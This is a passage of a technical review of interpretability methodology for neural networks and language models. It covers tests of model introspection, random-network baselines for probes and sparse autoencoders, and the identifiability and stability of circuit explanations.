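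Some doubt remains about how specific the gates are. Many of them are active on text that leads up to negative answers of all kinds, so suppressing them might weaken "no" on other questions too. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that injections changed none of Gemma's answers to 100 factual questions, but counting changed answers would miss smaller shifts in the log-odds. Recording the log-odds and the gate features on those same questions would be a better test.

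### Its own state, or anything odd?

If an experiment has only normal and injected trials, the injection is the only unusual thing that happens in it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the unusual thing was in the text. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, and the researchers did not change the activations.

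Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the normal and injected trials, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. The team then offered three answers: nothing, a manipulated prompt, or manipulated activations. Llama performed near chance, Qwen mostly chose "nothing", and Gemma-3-27B also failed. Results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are consistent with these findings, since it did about equally well when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it they had retrained its weights.

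These failures are strong evidence that the reports do not track injections in particular. They are weaker evidence against introspection, because a model could detect that its state is unusual without knowing the cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, but they want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, and they note that a simple rule that flags activations that are too long would also detect injections. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspective access if the report depends on that change and does not just translate it directly into words. More trials won't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about what "introspection" should mean.

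### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B and had no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80 controls. The researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way up as in Claude, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald used the same model, and their rate of correct naming was 13% at layer 30 but only 0.7% at layer 80, so the two sets of results agree where they overlap.

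The 400 trials also covered only two concepts, love and text in capitals, and concepts vary widely in how well they work. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma five tries at each of 150 concepts, it never identified 80 of them. Two concepts drawn at random from that list would both be among those 80 about 28% of the time, however many trials each got. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model, which is another possible cause.

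A null result like this is more informative if the same procedure has detected the ability in a system known to have it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests its procedure on a model trained to detect steering. For directions not used in training, the procedure separated trials with an injection from trials without one by more than five standard deviations.

### Which explanations survive, and for which models

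| Model | Excluded or made unlikely | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | A push towards "yes" strong enough to change unrelated answers | A weaker push combined with leakage; an anomaly without content |
| Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | A general push towards "yes" | An anomaly without content, which the wrong guesses favour; agreement with strange claims at many layers |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Generic noise; simple leakage of the word | A trace of the concept that the model does not recognise as injected |
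| Gemma-3-27B | A single "yes" direction; leakage as the main source of the names | Sensitivity to anything odd, including odd prompts |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B | Detection of injections in particular | Sensitivity to anything odd |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A push towards "yes" as the explanation of locating injections and judging their strength | The same push as the full explanation of its yes-or-no answers |

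The third explanation, that a model can detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content, has held up best across these models. It also fits most of the results for Claude, including those with negated vectors. The most useful next experiments on Claude would be the three-way test with odd prompts and a comparison of log-odds on control questions, but only Anthropic can inject vectors into the models that Lindsey used.

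## Testing the method on a network or dictionary with nothing to find

Random vectors, control vectors and control questions all test one particular vector, but the method that produced it might have produced an equally convincing one from a network that had learned nothing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell upset messages from calm ones, and it classifies 86% of new messages correctly. She then gives every weight in the model a random value, records the activations again and trains a new probe, which classifies 78% correctly. The random network has learned nothing about moods, so only the eight-point difference is evidence that training gave the model anything. If she had compared the first probe only with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, she would have attributed 36 points to training.

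The random network is a computational null, a system altered so that it cannot contain the claimed mechanism. The researcher runs the whole method on it, from recording activations to computing the final score. This test is easier to run on artificial networks than on brains, since nobody can build a second brain with the same anatomy but random connections.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls, and the table adds random circuits to them. An embedding is the list of numbers that a token starts with.

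| Null | What it leaves intact | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the identity of each token | Does the result need a trained network? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the model has learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons or coordinates? |
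| Shuffled labels | The activations | Could the method fit any labels at all? |
| Partly trained network | What the model had learned by then | When in training did the result appear? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network | Do these components matter more than others? |

Shuffled labels and random circuits leave the network alone and break its connection with the claim instead.

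Some nulls can't test some methods. If a matrix $R$ rotates every activation $x$, a linear probe's weights $w$ can be rotated too, and $(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$. The probe is exactly as accurate as before, so rotation can't test linear probes, though it is the right null for a claim about single neurons. A fully random network can't test steering, because its output is gibberish with or without the steering vector.

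### Saliency maps and control tasks

The best-known early use of a computational null concerned saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Some methods' maps hardly changed, although the classifier could no longer recognise anything. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They had looked right because people expect a bird classifier, for example, to rely on the bird's outline. Other methods passed the test because their maps degraded as the weights were randomised.

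Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a different worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A powerful probe might learn a task by itself and need the activations only to tell words apart. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as

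$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only five points. Hewitt and Liang found that commonly used probes were not very selective. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also change their ranking. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

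Selectivity measures how much a probe relies on memorising. Even a very simple probe can extract a lot of information from a network with random weights, so selectivity doesn't show how much the network's training contributed to the probe's performance.

### Probing a hundred random networks

*Dead Salmons* reports three probing experiments that directly measure what training contributes. Each compares a trained network with 100 random networks, using the same Monte Carlo p-value as for random vectors.

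The first used BERT and film reviews from IMDb. At each layer, the team averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe to classify the sentences as positive or negative from these averages. Probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at every layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat trained BERT. However, trained BERT's advantage over the average random network grew clearly in the later layers, so a larger test may well detect a real difference.

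In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only in those layers was it significantly higher than in the random networks. The probes' advantage over the random networks in those layers was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

The third experiment revisited a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, when given the place's name. This time the null networks combined the trained embeddings with random blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that a linear function of them accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The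 trained model's final layers scored higher than the null networks by about 25 standard deviations of the null networks' scores.

An advantage of 25 standard deviations is reliable but not necessarily large, because random networks of the same design may differ very little from one another. The null is also easier to beat than it looks, because a network whose blocks passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 at the last layer and beat the random blocks too. To show that the blocks add information about places, the final layers must also score above 0.45.

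### Why random networks score well

*Dead Salmons* repeats the salmon study's error on purpose. Without correction for the number of components, single components of a random BERT's activations correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. The probes, by contrast, really can read sentiment from a random network, and no statistical correction will remove that result.

Even when BERT's embeddings are random, they carry information from the text, because each of its roughly 30,000 tokens has its own vector of 768 numbers. Two random vectors of that length are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 0.036, so the average over a sentence reflects which tokens the sentence contains, much as a word count would. Given labelled examples, a probe can learn from this average that "superb" counts in a film's favour and "dull" against it.

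Random layers need not destroy this record. If a layer multiplies the activation $x$ by an invertible matrix $W$, a probe on the new activation can make exactly the same predictions as a probe with weights $w$ on the old one:

$$(W^{-\top}w)\cdot(Wx) = w\cdot x.$$

Real layers also apply nonlinear operations, which probably explains why $R^2$ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. But each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the original embedding remains part of the sum.

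Trained embeddings contain more than a token's identity. For example, a place whose name starts with "San" is more likely to be in California than in China, and training can encode this information in the embeddings, so later layers don't have to compute it.

Trained BERT does contain information about sentiment, and its early and late layers do contain information about parts of speech. *Dead Salmons* argues that researchers should report how much more of this information a probe can read from the trained network than from the null, and suggests using tasks whose answers a linear probe can't read from the tokens.

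Upset people write "crying" and "please help" more often than calm people do, so a random network would separate upset from calm writers quite well in the researcher's ordinary messages. She also has formal letters from upset people and slangy notes from cheerful ones. If she matches the vocabulary of these two sets, a random network should do little better than guessing, and the trained model's score would be easier to interpret.

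### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

If a random network retains so much of its input, methods that need no labels may find plausible features in it too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they replaced every token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

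They scored the features automatically. A language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random networks had overlapping scores across layers, while the noise control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both networks roughly equally well. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, and a 2023 Anthropic study found a clear gap between the two in a one-layer transformer. The problem therefore seems to get worse in larger models, which are the ones people most want to explain.

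Weights redrawn at random to match the variance of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained network's than the weights from before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the sizes of the weights matter, much as the length of a steering vector does. Using only the weights from before training as the null would have made the trained network look more distinctive than it does against the redrawn weights.

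The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature responds only to "dog" and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their features mostly detected one token or a few. For a feature that responds only to "dog", the explanation "the word dog" is correct and earns a high score. The score measures only whether an explanation fits the activations, so a feature can score highly even if it required no learning.

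Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a random network has activations that an SAE can describe. The simpler is that language is already a sparse mixture, since any given sentence involves only a few of all possible topics and words. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

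A random network may preserve sparse structure already in its input, so that the same few features are active but in new directions. It could also create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, a small random network turned even Gaussian noise into outputs that a sparse autoencoder could describe with fewer features than the noise itself. The experiment does not establish which effect dominates in transformers.

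### Dictionaries with random directions

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In separate versions, they fixed the directions at random values, fixed the encoder's weights at random values, or trained the directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

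They tested each dictionary in several ways. The probing test used the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as a text's language or someone's profession. The editing test took a word such as "Paris", replaced some of its features with those of "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed the city in Japan but still said that people there speak French. The results below are for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

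| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's summary, the best random baseline scores 0.87 on automatic interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The summary concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs. However, the table shows that the baseline scores come from different baselines, and none of the three came close to full training on every measure. The dictionary with fixed random directions did nearly as well at probing but far worse at editing. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

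The probing scores also look closer than they are, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.50. The fixed random directions achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's improvement above that baseline. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The only baseline that matched the trained dictionary on editing was the least random one. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above the mean for a random direction, so such a dictionary can still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues also tried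 a limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen direction, or 15 standard deviations, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. These results show that an SAE can do well on the editing test without its features pointing accurately at anything. They do not show that random directions are enough, and the row with fixed directions suggests that they aren't.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features (73,728 in this case), some will match almost any concept by chance. This is the same problem as picking the best of 20 layers, on a much larger scale. A researcher who searches an SAE for the feature that best separates upset messages from calm ones should therefore run the same search in a dictionary with random directions and compare the best feature from each.

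They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, added about 20 at a time to make each activation, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

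When all 3,200 directions were equally common, one of the weaker types of dictionary recovered only three of them while explaining 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions, at least on artificial data with independent features. TopK's success did not extend to real activations, where its random baselines again performed nearly as well.

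### A method that finds nothing in random networks

Some methods do pass this kind of check. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) propose reading concepts from the signs of single coordinates of the residual stream. They run each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and record whether each coordinate is positive or negative. For a concept such as "animal", they take 50 example words and look for coordinates whose sign separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate scores 0.5 if its sign is unrelated to the concept and 1 if it separates the words perfectly. A concept counts as found if at least one coordinate scores 0.75 or higher.

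| Model | Concepts found, trained | Concepts found, random weights | Average score, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 | 0.68 |

Even in the trained models, the best coordinate for a random set of 50 words can score about 0.63 to 0.65, because there are thousands of coordinates to choose from. The random Qwen and Gemma networks scored no higher. The paper gives two sets of average scores for the three trained networks, 0.76 to 0.84 alongside this check and 0.85 to 0.88 in the main results. Both are well above the random networks' scores. Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for concepts without example words. They found none in two of the random networks and one in the random Mistral network, a meaningless group that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

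The method passes where the sentiment probes failed because a random network is less likely to meet its requirement. A probe can combine hundreds of coordinates and learn separately what "superb" and "dull" imply. This method requires a single coordinate to have the same sign for most of 50 different animals. In a random network, "dog" and "cat" have unrelated embeddings, so the coordinate is about equally likely to be positive or negative for each animal.

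Nalagatla and colleagues used only one random network per model, but an unlucky draw couldn't plausibly explain the gap between 175 concepts and none.

Random weights test whether the structure needs training. The paper's more surprising claim, that the model's own coordinates are the right ones to read, needs a different baseline, which is a random rotation of the trained activations. After such a rotation, two activations separated by an angle of $\theta$ radians are expected to have the same sign on a fraction $1-\theta/\pi$ of the coordinates. Similar activations would therefore still have similar sign patterns, and the method might find many of the same concepts in randomly chosen coordinates.

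### Random circuits and random features

The same reasoning applies to circuits, which are sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into statistical tests. One test compares how well the proposed circuit and random circuits of the same size reproduce the model's behaviour. Another compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random ones. A further test checks whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. Of the six circuits they examined, those built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. *Dead Salmons* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the ones it recommends.

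Random circuits can be too easy to beat, just as evenly random directions are. If a random circuit keeps a tenth of all connections, a particular path of five connections has a one in 100,000 chance of surviving intact. Most random circuits would then fail because their paths are broken, regardless of how good the proposed circuit is. Random circuits made of complete paths from input to output give a fairer comparison.

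Random features from the same dictionary can serve a similar purpose. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examines a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The usual procedure found five families of concepts in an SAE's features. But when the experimenters patched single features, only one family's effects stood out from those of random features, at 4.5 times the size. That family concerned how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price. Probes could read several of the other concepts from the SAE, but patching gave no sign that the network relied on those features more than on random ones.

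### Weak metrics or empty dictionaries?

When trained and random systems score nearly the same, the trained dictionary may contain little of value, or the metric may be unable to detect what it contains. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. present their results as criticism of the metrics and explicitly do not conclude that SAEs fail.

Suppose a dictionary of real features gets a high interpretability score with probability 0.95, and one with nearly random directions gets it with probability 0.9. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. Anyone who had counted the score as strong evidence should return to their earlier confidence that the features are real, but has no reason to go below it. To conclude that dictionaries contain no real features, they would need a metric that reliably detects good dictionaries and finds none.

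There is independent evidence that some metrics are weak. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that two should not be used and that the others were noisier than people had assumed. Shi and colleagues' survey describes one of Chanin's checks, which used artificial data and a dictionary made of the true directions with exactly the right activations. One of the two rejected metrics ranked this perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. An earlier study had found that a random transformer scored higher than a trained one on the other rejected metric.

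Other tests do separate trained systems from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers trained on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. Board reconstruction scored 0.85 with the best SAEs, compared with 0.01 with SAEs on a random transformer. The scores for how well single features matched properties of the board were 0.48 and 0.11. Another study edited a few features to try to control which of two people in a sentence GPT-2 picks as the recipient of something. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did markedly worse at this than trained ones.

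Trained dictionaries therefore do capture something learned, at least in these cases, and the reply about weak metrics is largely right. But it does not support claims that rest on those metrics. An interpretability score of 0.90, for example, is little evidence of learned features unless the random baseline scores much lower. Heap and colleagues add that chess may be a poor guide to language, because concepts that matter in chess need not be rare in the way most words and topics are.

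Linear probes on the same trained chess network scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs missed a good deal of what the network represented. The probes also needed a random-network baseline. On a random network, they could predict with a score of 0.89 whether a player still had the right to castle, because that right tends to disappear as the game goes on and can be predicted from the length of the record.

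## Rival explanations that pass the same interventions

A proposed circuit can outperform every random circuit of its size and still be one of several that do equally well. If two explanations both beat a baseline, that baseline can't show which is right. More data won't help either if the explanations make the same predictions for every planned measurement, because the likelihood ratio will always be 1.

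Identifiability is whether the planned measurements could, in principle, single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always predict different distributions of data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adapts the idea to neural networks. The researcher specifies the explanations she will consider, the questions about the network they must answer, and how she will measure their errors. Her task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the smallest error, ignoring differences she doesn't care about. She can often detect in advance that a task is not identifiable by looking for two columns in her table of predictions that match in every row.

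### Two nodes that copy the same input

*Dead Salmons* works through a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. A common test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. {A} passes because the output becomes "A or 0", which still equals X. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because the test changes nothing. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

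Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

Setting the nodes one at a time does separate the circuits. A circuit that includes the node being set predicts the output from that node's new value, with any node outside the circuit still at 0, while a circuit that omits the node predicts no change.

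| Intervention | Input X | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

The wrong predictions are in bold. Only {A, B} predicts every row correctly, so the smallest-circuit rule had eliminated the best description of the network. In the last two rows, the output stays at 1 when either A or B alone is removed. This is the same redundancy that made the ablations of selective neurons hard to interpret.

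Adding measurements can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, it was easy to see which measurements would help, but in a large network a backup route may operate on only some inputs, and finding the interventions that expose it is an open problem. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that still fits until someone finds those interventions. In this example, that means reporting that either node is enough.

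### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed the interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that matched the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

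They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, a form of patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is one such intervention. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements, so the type of test that resolved the A-or-B example did not single out one explanation here.

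Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so they overstate the number of different algorithms that fit.

Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

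### Causal scrubbing

A loosely worded hypothesis about a circuit can survive because nobody has worked out what it rules out. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, which turns a hypothesis into a set of replacements that should make no difference. If the hypothesis calls an activation irrelevant, the experimenter replaces it with the same activation from a randomly chosen input. If it says that an activation carries only one property of the input, she replaces it with the activation from another input that shares the property. She makes all the replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains:

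$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the average error, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the error when the model's outputs are paired with the wrong inputs. A hypothesis that accounts for everything scores 100%.

In the A-or-B network, B is irrelevant under the hypothesis {A}, so B takes its value from a random input. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the output is wrong a quarter of the time, when X is 0 and the random input is 1. Shuffled outputs would be wrong half the time, so {A} recovers only 50% of the loss, while {A, B} recovers all of it. Setting B to 0 had hidden the mistake because a 0 doesn't change the result of an "or".

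If everything is relevant under a hypothesis, nothing can be replaced and the score is automatically 100%, so a high score means little unless readers know how much the experimenter replaced. The score can also be high because errors cancel in the average, with some replacements making the model worse and others making it better.

If two hypotheses sort the test inputs into the same groups, they allow the same replacements and get the same score. Suppose the researcher with the upset-user vector $v$ claims that the activation along $v$ carries only whether the user is upset. She would test this by swapping that part of the activation between pairs of upset messages and between pairs of calm ones. If all her upset messages are informal and all her calm ones are formal, she would make the same swaps to test whether it carries only whether the wording is informal. To distinguish the two hypotheses,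 she again needs the formal letters from upset people.

### A direction that creates the effect it seems to explain

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis somebody has already written down. Other methods search for one by adjusting a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, and the search can succeed even if the network doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens.

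Patching along a unit vector $u$ replaces only the part of an activation $h$ that lies along $u$ with the corresponding part of another input's activation $h'$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (u\cdot h' - u\cdot h)\,u.$$

For this to change the output as intended, the two inputs must differ along $u$, and movement along $u$ must affect the output. A misleading $u$ gets these properties from two unrelated parts. The disconnected part differs between the inputs but does not affect anything later in the network, while the dormant part could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

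Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Suppose $x=1$ and we patch from an input of 5 along $u=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that leaves out the third value. The two inputs' hidden values are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$, and the patch changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value with 5. This happens because the inputs differ in the disconnected value, and patching that difference along $u$ also changes the dormant one.

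Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the smallest GPT-2. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had traced this to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and to heads in later layers that use it. Although the feed-forward block in layer 8 had seemed to contribute almost nothing, the team searched it for a direction that would make the model respond as if the names had swapped places. They ran the same search on the residual stream just after the block.

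The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

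In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the model's output. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected, which gives a search plenty to work with. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the real signal. (No part of the stream is strictly disconnected there, so the team removed the part that three of the important later heads don't read.)

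In the toy network, the distinction between a real and an illusory direction depends partly on how the hidden values are described, because rotating them can swap the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block's neurons with the part of the residual stream that bypasses them. The block could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because they expect to find apparently illusory directions in every feed-forward block between two communicating components.

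### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A search is more likely to mislead when it isn't limited to linear directions. Researchers who test an algorithm with interchange interventions often use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

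Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions. The most important are that every layer's activations still identify the input, that for any output, each layer has some activation that would produce it, and that the network solves the task. Because of the first assumption, a complicated enough map has all the information it needs to compute the algorithm's answer after an exchange. Because of the second, the map can always supply an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation credited to the network.

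Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, the model had to choose between two names, and the algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, randomly initialised Pythia models matched this algorithm on 100% of interventions, although they could not do the task. A small random network for comparing pairs of inputs matched another algorithm on over 80% of interventions, where guessing would match about 50%.

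The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but finding it can be hard. One algorithm, which simply stored the first input, stayed near 50% with every map the team trained. The maps for the name task also failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore an easy way to catch this kind of overfitting, as is running the search on a random network. But new names would not have exposed the illusory direction in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues had already tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

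Restricting the search to linear maps makes the results look more trustworthy. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map will miss a variable that the model stores in a non-linear way, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the answer.

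### Unstable circuits and scores that choose the worse one

If several circuits fit, an automated search may return a different one on each run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For GPT-2 on the name task, they computed the exact effect of every connection for every input, and found that a single connection's effect varied widely between similar sentences. Fast approximations added further noise, and the rules for choosing which connections to keep could turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits.

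They then searched for circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated each search on 100 resampled datasets and varied the prompts and the method's settings. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of variation, which is a good reason to distrust a circuit from a single run.

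A search can return different circuits on different runs because of noise or because several explanations are tied, and more data would reduce only the noise. On the A-or-B network, a search that picks the smallest circuit and breaks ties at random would return {A} half the time and {B} the other half, though both are faithful and they share no components. If it broke ties alphabetically, it would return {A} every time, so a stable result doesn't prove that the explanation is unique.

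A researcher with many circuits to choose from will probably keep the one with the best score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual score identifies the better circuit. This score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when the experimenter replaces all signals from outside the circuit. They judged each circuit by the share of new prompts on which it gave the full model's answer, always using replacement signals from other prompts. They started with published circuits for four tasks and swapped some components for others, keeping all circuits for a task the same size.

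The table shows how often the score preferred the circuit that did worse on the yardstick, for pairs of altered circuits.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing documentation for code | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
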